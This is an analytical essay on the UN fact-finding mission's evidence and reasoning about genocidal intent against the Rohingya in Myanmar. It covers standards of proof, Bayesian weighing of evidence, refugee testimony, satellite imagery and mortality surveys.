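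The Myanmar mission knew this litigation and cited Ušacka's dissent in its footnotes as the source for its list of factors relevant to genocidal intent. The ruling interprets a treaty on criminal trials and does not bind a UN mission, but if "reasonable grounds" means the same thing in both settings, the mission did not need to rule out other explanations. A reader could then accept the mission's formal conclusion and still consider expulsion a reasonable explanation of what happened in Rakhine State.

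The ruling also creates a problem for the mission. If showing that intent is the only reasonable conclusion amounts to proof beyond reasonable doubt, then a mission that dismissed every alternative as unreasonable seems to have reached the criminal standard, which it said it had not applied. The best answer is that the mission could consider intent the only reasonable explanation of the facts it had found, while admitting that it had found those facts only on reasonable grounds, from outside the country and without hearing the army's evidence. A trial might show that some of the facts were wrong, which could undermine the inference. The mission does not spell this out, but its paragraphs are hard to reconcile any other way.

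There is reason to ask more of a mission than of a judge who signs an arrest warrant. A low threshold for an arrest is fair because the suspect can expect stricter tests later. Munyan, writing about the Rohingya, observes that the law on genocidal intent comes mainly from courts that try individuals, while human rights bodies usually make the first assessment. A court may never check that assessment, so the mission was right to consider other explanations even if its standard did not require it to.

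### An example with three purposes

Suppose an army has attacked a minority and a careful observer has studied the evidence. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the army meant to destroy the group, a 35 per cent chance that it meant only to expel it, and a 15 per cent chance that it meant only to punish it for a rebel attack. These numbers are invented, not estimates for Myanmar. So that the chances add up to 100 per cent, an army that wanted both to destroy and to expel the group counts only under "destroy".

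| Standard | Would she find an intent to destroy? |
|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Yes |
| Reasonable grounds, as the ICC's appeals judges read it | Yes, because it is a reasonable conclusion, even though others are open |
| Balance of probabilities | No, because 50 per cent is not more likely than not |
| Only reasonable inference | No, because expulsion at 35 per cent is also reasonable |
| Fully conclusive evidence | No |
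| Beyond reasonable doubt | No |

The best of several explanations can still be no more likely than the others combined. This explains the third row, which may seem odd because destruction is easily the most likely of the three purposes. A judge who simply chose the best available explanation would accept destruction as the purpose.

If the first two probabilities were swapped, so that expulsion had 50 per cent and destruction 35, there would probably still be reasonable grounds on the ICC's reading to believe in an intent to destroy, even though the observer thinks expulsion more likely. The mission's own definition fits this result less well. It requires that a prudent person could conclude that something occurred, and it would be strange to conclude that while believing it probably did not.

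The "only reasonable inference" test is also harder to apply than the table suggests, because there is no rule for when an explanation stops being reasonable. Suppose that further evidence leaves expulsion and punishment each with a 5 per cent chance of being the correct explanation. A judge who considers them one at a time might dismiss both, and would still have a one in ten chance of being wrong to find an intent to destroy. The mission considered the alternatives one at a time.

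### What a piece of evidence adds

The observer's 50 per cent should change when she learns something new, and the likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rule for using it comes from Bayes' theorem:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

A 50 per cent probability of an intent to destroy means odds of 1 to 1. Suppose she now learns that soldiers shot at families who were already crossing the border. She thinks this would happen 60 per cent of the time if the army meant to destroy the group, and 20 per cent if it meant only to expel or punish the group. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. The odds become 3 to 1, so the probability of an intent to destroy rises to 75 per cent. The probability of an intent to expel falls to 17.5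 per cent, and that of an intent to punish falls to 7.5 per cent.

Hate speech by officers would raise her estimate much less. If she expects it 90 per cent of the time from an army bent on destruction and 75 per cent of the time from the others, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and an estimate of 50 per cent rises to about 55. Shocking evidence can be weak evidence of intent if it is almost as likely under the rival explanations.

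Evidence can also lower the odds. Suppose the army left the road to the border open, and that this is three times as probable if it meant only to expel or punish the group as it is if it meant to destroy it. The ratio is then one third, which cancels out the evidence of the shooting and returns her estimate to 50 per cent.

Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the original odds by 27 and raise her probability to about 96 per cent. But three villages in which soldiers shot at fleeing families are not three independent pieces. If one general gave one order, the second and third villages confirm that he gave it but add little about why. *Proving Genocide* makes a similar point without the arithmetic. It argues that similar conduct in many places mainly shows that someone directed or coordinated it, and that other evidence, such as the scale and severity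 of the violence or what leaders said, shows what they were trying to achieve.

The starting odds also matter, and there is no agreed way to set them. An investigator who notes that armies expel minorities far more often than they try to destroy them might start with a 5 per cent probability of genocidal intent, or odds of 1 to 19. To reach 95 per cent, she would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 361. If she started at 50 per cent, she would need a ratio of only 19. A history of persecution is a good reason to start higher, but an investigator who uses it to set the starting odds cannot count it again as evidence.

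The mission did not use likelihood ratios, but one passage of its detailed findings shows why both halves of the ratio matter. The mission suggested working in reverse, by asking what the authorities would have done if they had wished to destroy the Rohingya, and wrote that the authorities' actions read like a "check-list" (para. 1440). This addresses only the top half of the ratio, which is how likely those actions were if the authorities intended destruction. The bottom half is how likely the actions were without that intent, and an army that wanted only to expel the Rohingya might have done many of the same things. The mission had already discussed expulsion a few paragraphs earlier, so its case does not depend on the checklist alone.

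### Whether a standard of proof is a probability

Many lawyers and philosophers would object that a record of what other armies intended cannot prove what this one intended, however high the percentage that had genocidal intent. A good example is a yard of a hundred prisoners, ninety-nine of whom join in killing a guard, where nobody can tell which one refused. If prosecutors charge one of the hundred at random, the probability that he is guilty is 99 per cent, but no court should convict him on that basis, because none of the evidence is about him in particular.

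A percentage also does not show how much evidence is behind it. An observer may say 50 per cent after reading hundreds of interviews, or because she knows nothing. The mission's definition addresses this by requiring enough reliable primary information before anyone draws a conclusion, and a probability cannot replace that requirement. The inputs to the calculation are uncertain too, since nobody knows that soldiers intent on expulsion would shoot at fleeing families 20 per cent of the time.

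These objections show that a court could not pick a number and convict whenever the evidence passes it. They are much weaker against using probability to check reasoning. A judge can reject the 20 per cent figure and still see that evidence which fits two explanations equally well cannot decide between them, or that several small doubts can add up to a large one. Probability also helps to identify why people disagree. Someone who accepts all the mission's facts but rejects its inference may think the violence more consistent with expulsion than the mission did, may have started out more sceptical, or may want more certainty before using the word genocide. More evidence from Rakhine State might settle the first disagreement, but it would not settle how much certainty the word requires.

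## Gathering evidence without entering Myanmar

The mission already existed when ARSA attacked on 25 August 2017, so it could send a team to Bangladesh at once to interview people who had just fled. Its staff kept returning for several weeks at a time until July 2018. Most of its evidence about the clearance operations comes from these interviews. It used satellite images, medical examinations, official statements and documents from inside Myanmar mainly to check the refugees' accounts and fill gaps in them.

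### Interviews with refugees

According to its detailed findings for the UN Human Rights Council, the mission conducted 875 interviews, more than 600 of them about the 2017 operations. Nearly 40 per cent of interviewees were women. Besides Rohingya, the mission spoke to ethnic Rakhine, Bamar (Myanmar's majority group), Kaman and Hindus, and to some former officials and members of armed groups. It could not interview any serving officials or soldiers. It collected information in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the United Kingdom. China and India did not answer its requests to visit.

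Staff found Rohingya witnesses by visiting different parts of the camps unannounced and speaking to people there. On each visit they gave priority to the newest arrivals. When they heard of a massacre, they also looked for more people from that village. The mission describes the unannounced visits as "random selection", but this was not random sampling in the statistical sense, because nobody drew names from a list of all refugees.

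This is a good way to find out what happened in one village, but it doesn't reliably show how common something was. For example, the mission reported that 80 per cent of the rapes it corroborated were gang rapes, and that the Tatmadaw committed 82 per cent of those. These percentages describe only the cases it found. A gang rape in front of a whole village leaves more witnesses than a rape by one man indoors, so the real proportion of gang rapes may have been lower.

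Interviewers can suggest answers to refugees, and witnesses can repeat each other's stories. To guard against the first problem, the mission said it followed UN guidance on fact-finding and consistently probed what people told it. It considered how each witness knew something, what they could have seen from where they were, how well they were likely to remember it, and why they were talking. It also treated honesty and accuracy separately, since an honest witness can be wrong. But it published neither its questions nor its interview records, so readers have to trust that the questions were not leading.

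The Mission tried to limit the influence of shared stories by holding most interviews in private and not depending on any one organisation or person to find witnesses. Where it could, it chose people who had not yet spoken to a journalist or another investigator. Someone who has told a story several times may have learned which parts listeners want to hear. Neighbours in a crowded camp could still talk to each other. Better protection probably came from working quickly, and from the similar descriptions of attacks given by people who came from villages far apart and had fled by different routes.

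The second source that the mission required for each incident could be someone who had heard of it from a person they knew, but rumours did not count. It could also be a summary of testimony in another organisation's report, and the mission then tried to question the researcher who had written it. For rape and torture, the mission accepted a single account if it fitted the pattern in the area. This exception is more worrying, because if the pattern was also made up of such accounts, they would be supporting each other. Physical injuries were important here as evidence that did not depend on what anyone said.

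The mission carried out a forensic analysis of the injuries of more than 50 people it had interviewed, using photographs and sometimes medical records. Most of the injuries supported the person's account, some strongly. A few were too unspecific to help either way, and one undermined the allegation. A 15-year-old girl who described being gang-raped by soldiers had a violent bite mark on each cheek. Medical reports from Bangladesh also confirmed that many gunshot patients had been shot from behind, which is consistent with being shot while running away.

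A wound can confirm that someone was shot but not who fired. The mission also noted that it mostly met the "walking wounded", since people with worse injuries often did not survive the journey. This bias affects all the testimony, because those closest to the killing were the least likely to survive to describe it. Survivors could report what soldiers did and sometimes what they shouted, but not what orders the soldiers had received.

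### Satellite images

UNOSAT, the UN's satellite analysis programme, examined images of northern Rakhine taken between 25 August 2017 and 18 March 2018. Of roughly 993 villages, it found 178 totally destroyed and 214 partially destroyed, 392 in all. Of these, 277 were in Maungdaw, 96 in Buthidaung and 19 in Rathedaung.

The mission's figure of about 37,700 destroyed structures is an estimate. UNOSAT's analysts counted buildings in sample areas and used a linear regression to estimate how many had stood in the rest of the damaged area. They said the margin of error was "as low as 10 per cent", which sounds like a best case. Even with a 10 per cent margin, the true number could be between about 33,900 and 41,500.

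The fires were harder to date because the operations took place during the monsoon, when clouds often hid the ground. The mission relied heavily on images from 16 September, by which time about 30,800 structures in 279 villages had been destroyed. The dates on UNOSAT's map show when analysts detected the damage, so a village first seen in ruins on 16 September could have burned on any day since the last clear image of it.

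The timing of the fires matters because the government claimed that the clearance operations ended on 5 September. An image from 16 September cannot show whether a village burned on the 4th or the 14th, but later images show that some villages burned after the 5th. Goke Pi in Buthidaung was intact on 25 September and largely burned by 11 October. UNOSAT detected about 6,900 more destroyed structures after 16 September. It thought some 1,700 had probably burned earlier but been hidden by cloud, which leaves around 5,200, or 14 per cent of the total. Mission staff in Bangladesh also photographed large plumes of smoke across the border on 15 and 17 September.

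The images are most useful for showing which settlements did not burn. In at least 22 places, Rohingya settlements were destroyed while others in the same village tract were untouched. Satellite images don't show ethnicity, so the analysts inferred it from the buildings. The intact settlements tended to have straight rows of houses, iron roofs and often a pagoda, while the burned ones were laid out irregularly and usually had thatched roofs. In several mixed villages, witnesses confirmed who had lived where.

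The images suggest that people lit the fires deliberately. In some places whole clusters of houses had burned while the vegetation around them had not. Images of two Maungdaw villages on 5 September show many separate fires burning at once, which is hard to explain unless people were lighting them. Thatch catches fire more easily than iron, so an accidental fire might also have stopped at the edge of a Rakhine settlement, but it would not explain these other patterns well.

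The images still do not show who those people were. The government said that ARSA had burned Rohingya villages, but the mission's 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council states that it found no indication of this. That finding rests mainly on witnesses, who described soldiers setting houses alight with "launchers" and Rakhine men following with petrol to burn what was left. The mission thought the launchers were probably rocket-propelled grenades or recoilless rifles, both of which the Tatmadaw has. The locations also give the finding some support, since the burning extended far beyond the places ARSA had attacked. For example, soldiers burned Sin Oe Pyin in Buthidaung on or around 26 August, although neither the government nor anyone else had reported an ARSA attack nearby.

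After the burning, bulldozers levelled damaged houses, some surviving ones and the vegetation, until dozens of villages had disappeared. The mission treated this as destruction of criminal evidence. It had that effect whatever the purpose, because some of the flattened ground had contained graves and burned bodies, and satellite images could not substitute for examining them.

### Official statements, documents and photographs

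The mission relied on the Myanmar authorities for some facts that refugees could not supply. It took the times and places of many ARSA attacks from the Facebook posts of the government's Information Committee. It also kept copies of posts that later disappeared, including a 2 September 2017 post by the Commander-in-Chief, Min Aung Hlaing, which it used as evidence of intent. It used photographs, videos (some filmed secretly) and internal documents only if it could authenticate them.

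Sometimes the mission drew a conclusion from what an official statement left out. The government reportedly claimed that only ARSA had planted landmines. But the military had announced recovering ARSA's improvised bombs and had never claimed to have found a landmine. Villagers from Sin Oe Pyin described soldiers laying mines about 15 feet apart along the main road. The omission alone would prove little, but it is consistent with the villagers' account.

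The mission inferred too much from another official text. Myanmar's repatriation agreement with Bangladesh contains a clause on children "born out of unwarranted incidents", which the mission read as an implicit admission that large numbers of rapes had occurred. The clause probably does refer to rape, but it does not specify who committed the rapes or how many there were, and diplomats may have included it without conceding anything.

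The official death count was of no use to the mission. A Tatmadaw investigation in November 2017 counted 520 people killed: 376 "terrorists", 13 members of the security forces and 131 others, whom it described as "ethnic/Hindu/Bengali people". The mission called this count "patently at odds" with the facts. For Inn Din, where security forces and villagers killed ten bound men, the mission could cite a Reuters investigation and a Tatmadaw statement about bodies found in the village cemetery.

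Leaked and confidential material is weak in a different way, because outsiders cannot examine it. For instance, the mission wrote that soldiers at a base in the capital reportedly received training in October 2012 that included a presentation called "Fear of extinction of the race", but the footnote gives only a file number. A court or prosecutor would want to know where the document came from and who attended.

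### Min Gyi, from testimony to finding

Min Gyi, which the Rohingya call Tula Toli, was home to about 4,300 Rohingya and 400 Rakhine and had a river on three sides. Between 26 and 29 August, soldiers attacked two village tracts on the opposite bank, and some survivors fled to Min Gyi. Witnesses said the village's Rakhine chairman told everyone to stay, saying the soldiers would not harm them.

According to the witnesses, soldiers came from the north between 8 and 9 a.m. on 30 August, with police and armed men from the Rakhine and other ethnic groups. They fired into the village and began to burn it. Many villagers ran to a large sandbank by the river, where the soldiers surrounded them. Some drowned trying to swim across. The soldiers then killed the men and boys, and later took the women and girls to houses in the village.

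UNOSAT's images show the Rohingya hamlets of Min Gyi standing on 25 May and destroyed by 16 September, with about 440 structures burned. The Rakhine village to the south is intact. The images confirm that the destruction happened and was selective, but the date of 30 August comes from people who were there. The table lists the support for each main finding, with the number of interviews the mission cites.

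| Finding about Min Gyi | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fire destroyed the Rohingya hamlets but not the Rakhine village | Satellite images and witnesses | The two images are almost four months apart |
| Soldiers killed the men on the riverbank | 13 interviews | Nobody examined the bodies |
| The attackers burned bodies in pits | 20 interviews | The mission could not visit the site |
| Soldiers raped women in the houses | 6 interviews, other confidential material and survivors' injuries | Few of the women survived |
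| Soldiers locked the houses and set them on fire | 17 interviews and survivors' burns | Burns do not show who lit the fire |
| The 99th Light Infantry Division took part | Descriptions of uniforms, and other sources the mission considered credible | No army records or soldiers' testimony |
| At least 750 people died | A list compiled by refugee volunteers | The mission could not verify the full list |

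The physical evidence from one survivor is unusually specific. She said that her daughter had woken her on the floor of a locked, burning house, and that they escaped when she broke down the door. The survivor's scars were on the right side of her body, on the leg, hand, wrist, forehead and cheek. The forensic analysis found this consistent with burning material falling on her as she lay on her left side. It would be difficult to invent a story that fitted those burns so well.

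Fewer interviews support other details. The mission cites thirteen interviews that mention a helicopter over the village, but only four that mention it unloading petrol. Five describe soldiers throwing children into the river, and two describe them throwing children onto a fire. The rarer details may still be true, since a terrified person in a crowd sees only part of what happens. But a reader should be more confident that the massacre happened than about each reported detail.

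Human Rights Watch had given much the same account nine months earlier. Its *Massacre by the River* (2017) describes how hundreds of uniformed soldiers, joined by Rakhine villagers carrying machetes and sticks, attacked Tula Toli on 30 August and trapped people by the river. Its researchers interviewed 18 survivors and used satellite images to confirm that the village had been completely destroyed, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar Military Massacred Hundreds in Rohingya Village*. The Human Rights Watch and UN investigations were not wholly independent, because both relied on refugees from the same village. But the mission preferred to interview people who had not spoken to anyone else, so it is less likely that the two simply interviewed the same people.

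Satellite evidence was also limited when the alleged perpetrator was ARSA. The government accused ARSA of burning the homes of the Mro, another minority, in a village across the river. The images showed that the homes had burned. The mission considered the accusation credible but said it had been unable to verify it.

### Surveys of refugees

The mission could not estimate a death toll from its interviews, because it had chosen many witnesses for what they knew about particular massacres. Such an estimate requires interviewing people chosen without regard to what happened to them, and several organisations did this in the same camps.

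Médecins Sans Frontières carried out six surveys in November 2017. Its staff asked a sample of households who had lived with them before the violence and what had happened to each person. About 2.26 per cent had died between 25 August and 24 September (uncertainty range 1.87 to 2.73 per cent). Applying that range to the roughly 504,000 new refugees in the areas surveyed gives between 9,425 and 13,759 deaths. The mission cited figures attributing between 6,759 and 9,867 of those deaths to violence, including the deaths of at least 730 children under five.

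The mission considered these numbers conservative, with good reason, since the surveys covered only the first month and a family that soldiers had killed entirely could not report its dead. But the surveys could also overcount if two households each reported the same dead brother. These problems add to the sampling error, so the figures are approximate.

Refugee volunteers instead compiled a list of victims' names, ages and villages. The list was still incomplete in 2018, when it included 9,208 people killed and 1,358 missing. The mission could not verify it but noted that it was in the same range as the surveys. The mission also cited an estimate of 22,000 to 25,000 deaths by the International State Crime Initiative, a research centre at Queen Mary University of London. The estimate of up to 10,000 deaths is therefore well supported as an order of magnitude, but less so as an exact figure.

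Results also varied between camps. The mission cited a Médecins Sans Frontières survey of two sites, which found that beatings caused 18.4 per cent of deaths. In the six surveys combined, beatings caused about 5 per cent of violent deaths. The mission should have used the combined figure, or at least explained that its own came from one part of the refugee population.

For its *Documentation of Atrocities in Northern Rakhine State*, the US State Department surveyed 1,024 randomly selected adults in the refugee camps in the spring of 2018. About four in five had seen someone killed, and about half had witnessed sexual violence. These results counter the suspicion that investigators had picked out a few dramatic stories from refugees who had mostly seen nothing of the kind. They are not rates of killing or rape, because many people can witness the same attack.

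Physicians for Human Rights, an American organisation that documents abuses through medical evidence, surveyed the leaders of some 600 Rohingya hamlets. Because one leader can describe what happened to a whole community, this kind of survey can quickly show how widespread the attacks were. But each hamlet's result depends on one person, who may have fled early or heard about most of the deaths from others. The organisation separately examined the wounds of survivors from the village of Chut Pyin, which is closer to what the mission did.

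All three surveys reduce the problem of how the mission chose its witnesses, but everyone still came from the refugee camps. Rohingya who stayed in Rakhine State may have had a different experience, perhaps because soldiers had left their villages alone, and no sample of refugees in Bangladesh can measure that difference.

### Objections to the mission's methods

At the Court's hearings in January 2026, Myanmar's counsel objected that the mission never had access to Rakhine State, that nobody had cross-examined its witnesses, that those witnesses came from one side, and that its mandate presumed violations.

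The complaint about the mandate has some basis. The Human Rights Council asked for facts about "alleged" violations, but also for "full accountability for perpetrators", which assumes there were perpetrators. Investigators with those instructions may look harder for guilt than for innocence. However, the Council adopted the resolution in March 2017, so it cannot have prejudged operations that began in August. The mission also investigated ARSA, and it did not attribute the killing of the Hindus at Kha Maung Seik to anyone, although blaming either side would have been easy.

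The mission also interviewed Rakhine, Hindus and former officials, so the charge that its witnesses came from one side is partly wrong. But it had no testimony from the most important witnesses, soldiers who could explain why their units had opened fire or say that armed men had been shooting from a particular house. It studied the military's public statements instead, but could not ask follow-up questions about them. Myanmar could have supplied soldiers' accounts but did not, even when the mission sent it the draft findings for correction.

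The lack of cross-examination is a harder problem, because mission staff tested their witnesses without an opponent who had an interest in finding mistakes. The published findings identify interviews only by codes, such as QI-071, so Myanmar could not know who had accused its troops or show that a witness had been somewhere else. The mission had strong reasons for secrecy. It had verified reprisals against people who talked to international investigators, and it dropped some leads because it could not keep the witnesses safe.

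Later investigators can partly make up for this. As the mission explained in its 2019 report, the UN Human Rights Council told it to verify, consolidate and preserve its evidence so that the Mechanism could use it. Witnesses who consent can then give statements to a prosecutor and face questions in court. Until they do, an untested interview is enough for a finding on reasonable grounds but should carry less weight in a trial.

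Myanmar refused the mission access, so it cannot fairly object that the mission never entered the country, but the evidence from inside is still missing. The mission argued that entering would not necessarily have produced more reliable information, because people there would have been afraid to talk. That is convincing for interviews in villages under army guard, but much less so for graves, cartridge cases, hospital registers and household lists, which don't depend on a witness's willingness to talk.

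Access to the army's records would have mattered even more. The mission could establish from Bangladesh that soldiers had burned villages and killed the people in them, but it could not read the army's orders, radio logs or officers' reports to their superiors. These would have been the most direct evidence of what the commanders intended.

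## How the mission reasoned from conduct to intent

The mission did not have the army's orders, so it had to infer the commanders' intent from their troops' conduct and from officials' public statements and actions. Most of this reasoning is in the genocide chapter of its 2018 detailed findings for the UN Human Rights Council (paras. 1388–1441), which covers the protected group, the prohibited acts and intent, in that order.

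### The group and the acts

Identifying a protected group was the easiest part of the analysis. The mission thought that the Rohingya could count as an ethnic, racial or religious group, or a combination of these, and noted that both the Rohingya and the authorities regard the Rohingya as distinct. Myanmar's refusal to use their name did not change this conclusion. If anything, the special rules that officials applied to the Rohingya showed that the officials treated them as a separate group.

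The evidence of killing was also strong. The mission verified clearance operations in 54 places and received first-hand accounts of operations in 22 more. It cited rape and survivors' wounds and lasting trauma as evidence of serious bodily or mental harm.

The other two acts are harder to establish because their definitions already include a purpose. Someone must have "calculated" the living conditions to destroy the group physically, or "intended" the measures to prevent births. The mission therefore had to infer purpose before it reached the chapter's section on genocidal intent. On living conditions, it cited travel restrictions, blocked aid, acute malnutrition and repeated expulsions. These harmed the Rohingya, but officials might have wanted to control them or make them leave rather than destroy them. Many of the restrictions had been in force for decades, and the Rohingya were still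 the majority in northern Rakhine in 2017.

On births, the mission cited the limits on marriage and children, and official warnings about "uncontrollable" Rohingya birth rates, although the 2014 census had shown no meaningful rise in the Muslim share of Myanmar's population. In 2018 the mission found that the authorities had imposed measures to prevent births, but its 2019 detailed findings for the UN Human Rights Council described this act as only "possibly" established. The change did not undermine the overall case, because killing alone satisfies the definition's requirement of a prohibited act.

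The mission accepted the narrow reading of "destroy" and grouped its evidence of intent under five headings. Each kind of evidence is useful only if an army that meant to destroy the Rohingya would be more likely to produce it than an army that only wanted to drive them out.

### Persecution and hate speech

The mission began with the decades of discrimination and the dehumanising language that accompanied it. In its shorter 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council, it gave the example of the Rakhine Nationalities Development Party, which had helped lead a hate campaign against the Rohingya. In November 2012 the party cited Hitler in an official publication and argued that "inhuman acts" were sometimes necessary to "maintain a race". After the 2012 violence, officials and other public figures increasingly called the Rohingya terrorists.

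Persecution and hate speech are good evidence that the army attacked the Rohingya because of who they were, but on their own they are weak evidence that it meant to destroy them. Years of describing a group as a threat to the nation make soldiers more willing to kill its members and the public more willing to tolerate the killing, which helps leaders who want to destroy the group. But governments that want to expel or subjugate a minority talk about it in much the same way, and the Rohingya had endured such language for years without killing on the scale of 2017.

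### What soldiers and commanders said

Statements by the attackers are closer to direct evidence. A woman whom soldiers had gang-raped along with her sister remembered one of the soldiers saying "We are going to kill Rohingya." On 26 August 2017 a soldier of the 99th Light Infantry Division wrote that he could not wait to go to Rakhine State because of the "Muslim dogs". The next day a police officer involved in the operations wrote on Facebook that he had long wanted to kill "these 'Kalar'", a slur for people of South Asian origin, and had only now got to do it. The mission compared such remarks with attackers' songs about exterminating the Tutsi, which judges had relied on in cases about the Rwandan genocide.

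Someone who wants to destroy a group is much more likely to say they wish to kill its members than someone who doesn't. But the soldiers who said this were junior and spoke for themselves, and the mission inferred only that the direct perpetrators might have had such an intent. Other soldiers threatened that the Rohingya must "leave the country and never come back, or be killed", for which the mission cites nine interviews. That threat is what a soldier would say if he wanted to drive people out.

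The most important statement by a commander is Min Aung Hlaing's Facebook post of 2 September 2017. At the height of the operations, he wrote that the "Bengali problem" had become "an unfinished job" despite the efforts of earlier governments, and that the present government was taking great care to solve it. The mission gave the post a lot of weight because the Commander-in-Chief linked the operations to a whole population, not just to ARSA.

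That is strong evidence against a purely military purpose, but it does not show what "finishing the job" meant. Earlier governments had taken away the Rohingya's legal status, restricted their lives and displaced large numbers of them in the 1970s and 1990s. A general who wanted to finish that work might have meant to expel the remaining Rohingya.

Some of the other statements fit an intent to expel even better. In 2012 President Thein Sein spoke of handing the Rohingya over to the UN refugee agency. At a 2015 rally the politician Nay Myo Wai did call for people to shoot and bury the Rohingya, but the mission did not connect him with the army's decisions two years later. The mission treated the lack of official condemnation as approval, but that silence is weaker evidence of intent than an order or a similar statement from a commander.

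### Plans to change the population

The authorities had tried for years to reduce the Rohingya share of Rakhine State's population. They had restricted marriages and births, and since the 1990s they had taken land for "model villages" and settled ethnic Rakhine or other Buddhists in them. After the 2017 operations, the government planned to settle other groups where Rohingya villages had stood.

The birth restrictions are the conduct most relevant to intent. Limiting how many children a minority has makes sense for an official who wants it to die out, but little sense for one who only wants to move it elsewhere. But a two-child limit mainly slows a population's growth, and a government could impose one on a minority it expected to keep under its control. The mission accepted that reducing a group is not the same as destroying it.

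The mission still thought that these policies supported the inference, and cited a 1996 decision of the Yugoslavia tribunal about Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader. The judges had inferred from a plan for an ethnically homogeneous state, together with violence against everyone else, that the planners contemplated destroying the other groups. That decision was a preliminary review of the charges and required only reasonable grounds. After a full trial, the tribunal convicted Karadžić of genocide at Srebrenica in 2016 but acquitted him of genocide in other Bosnian municipalities. The precedent therefore suits the mission's standard of proof, but the acquittal shows that this inference can fail at trial.

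### Organization

Survivors from all three townships described attacks with the same timing, sequence and weapons, and the same division of tasks among soldiers, police and Rakhine civilians. The mission also relied on the speed of the army's response and the preparations for it. Rakhine groups received weapons while the security forces were disarming Rohingya villagers. According to the mission's shorter report to the UN Human Rights Council, the military build-up began after Rakhine politicians met the Commander-in-Chief, and the police recruited Rakhine men on a "fast track".

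The mission concluded that nobody could reasonably call the attacks spontaneous or uncoordinated. This is convincing, because hundreds of separate units acting on impulse would not have behaved so similarly. The organization proves that there was a plan, but it doesn't establish genocidal intent, because removing more than 700,000 people would also take a great deal of organization. The similarity may also come partly from the "Four Cuts", an older doctrine under which the Tatmadaw has attacked villages since the 1960s to deprive armed groups of food, money, intelligence and recruits.

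The choice of victims reveals more about the purpose. The mission found that soldiers targeted children for killing and women and girls of reproductive age for rape. It also reported "indications" that they sought out educated, wealthy and influential men. Losing its children and leaders makes it much harder for a community to recover. Deliberately choosing these victims would therefore be evidence of an intent to destroy, but "indications" is a cautious word and the mission gave few details about the leaders.

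The mission also treated the army's own defence as evidence against it. In November 2017 the Commander-in-Chief's office claimed that troops had "strictly followed orders", and the mission argued that their superiors must then be responsible for what they did. The army denied in the same statement that its troops had broken the law, so it was not confessing to having ordered massacres. But the statement does make it harder for Myanmar to blame the killings on disobedient soldiers.

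### Scale and brutality

Soldiers killed babies, pregnant women and elderly people, and locked villagers inside burning houses. Rakhine men who accompanied them cut the throats of people too badly injured, too young or too old to escape. The mission found that the attackers made no effort to distinguish ARSA fighters from civilians. It cited a Rwanda tribunal judgment that a brutal attack on several thousand members of an ethnic group is itself a sign of intent to destroy the group.

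The mission would have done better to separate cruelty from the killing of people whom the soldiers could have let go. Torture and mutilation can terrify survivors into leaving, so an army trying to expel people might use them too. But at Min Gyi, soldiers killed people they had trapped by a river. An army that wanted only to expel them could have marched them towards Bangladesh. Such killing is considerably more likely if the soldiers wanted the victims dead for its own sake.

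The evidence is still mixed. The mission found that soldiers killed Rohingya on the journey and at border crossings, which suggests that leaving was not enough to save them. It also found that the army laid mines near the border in early September, apparently to stop people coming back, which suggests that commanders expected many Rohingya to survive. The scale and brutality of the violence are the mission's strongest evidence. By themselves, they are probably enough to meet the reasonable-grounds standard, but they do not make genocidal intent the only reasonable inference.

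### Whether the evidence is stronger together

The mission followed the criminal tribunals in holding that a finding of intent must be based on "all of the evidence, taken together" (para. 1416). It did not explain in detail why the combination should prove more than its parts, but there is a good argument that each part fills an obvious gap the others would leave. Persecution helps to show that the army chose its victims because they were Rohingya. Organization shows that the soldiers were carrying out a common plan, and the killing of trapped civilians suggests that the plan's aim went beyond removal.

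This argument works even if all the evidence comes from one massacre. At Min Gyi, the attackers left the Rakhine village standing, worked together and killed people who could not get away. An investigator can use each fact to answer a different question without counting the same evidence twice.

The mission's five kinds of evidence overlap a good deal, as the table shows, so they do not make its conclusion five times as well supported.

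| Evidence | Where the mission used it |
|---|---|
| Rape and mutilation | Serious harm, living conditions and prevention of births; then population policy, organization and brutality |
| Slurs by soldiers and officials | Hate speech; then statements of intent |
| Limits on marriage and births | Prevention of births; then population policy |
| Killing of children | Organization; then brutality |
| Decades of oppression | Living conditions; then persecution and organization |

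The conclusion can depend heavily on whether the five headings are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 20 per cent probability of genocidal intent and gives each heading a likelihood ratio of 2. If the headings are independent, the combined ratio is 32 and the probability rises to 89 per cent. If they amount to only two independent bodies of evidence, the combined ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 50 per cent.

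Some of the mission's evidence, such as laws and Facebook posts, does not depend on refugees' memories, so it would still stand if some of the interviews were wrong. But hostility to the Rohingya would produce discriminatory laws, slurs and brutal soldiers whether the army wanted to destroy the group or expel it. Once an observer knows about the hostility, she learns less from further signs of it. Most of the evidence that distinguishes destruction from expulsion comes from the killings, and from the sexual violence if its purpose was to prevent births.

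The mission found that attacks on civilians, sexual violence, ethnic abuse and impunity were common to the army's operations in Rakhine and in Kachin and Shan States. In northern Myanmar, a witness to a gang rape heard soldiers say that they would torture Kachin women "until you are extinct". Yet the mission found crimes against humanity in Kachin and Shan States, not genocide. If it was right about both places, hateful language and the army's usual methods cannot explain the difference, so the larger scale of the violence against the Rohingya and the long effort to reduce their numbers must explain most of it.

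The mission was right that its evidence was stronger when taken together, especially as proof of a coordinated attack on the Rohingya as a group. But listing it under five headings makes the evidence of an intent to destroy look broader than it is.

### What the mission added in 2019

In August 2019 the mission argued in a separate paper, the UN Human Rights Council's *Sexual and gender-based violence in Myanmar* (2019), that the Tatmadaw had shown genocidal intent partly through the "widespread and systematic killing of women and girls" (quoted in Upadhyay, *Myanmar military's sexual violence against Rohingya shows 'genocidal intent'*, 2019). A year earlier it had written more cautiously that the rapes "may very well have been aimed at" the women's ability to have children.

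Some evidence suggests that the sexual violence was meant to prevent births. Most victims were of childbearing age or younger, attackers often mutilated their genitals, and stigma made survivors less likely to marry. The mission thought commanders would have known of these effects. But commanders can know that rape will reduce births without ordering it for that reason. The mission had also described sexual violence in Rakhine, Kachin and Shan States as a strategy to "intimidate, terrorise or punish" civilians. Even in 2019 it used both explanations, according to JURIST's *UN calls for justice for victims of sexual and gender-based violence* (2019). Both could be true, but the deliberate injuries to reproductive organs are the best evidence of an intent to prevent births, because terror alone explains them less well than it explains rape.

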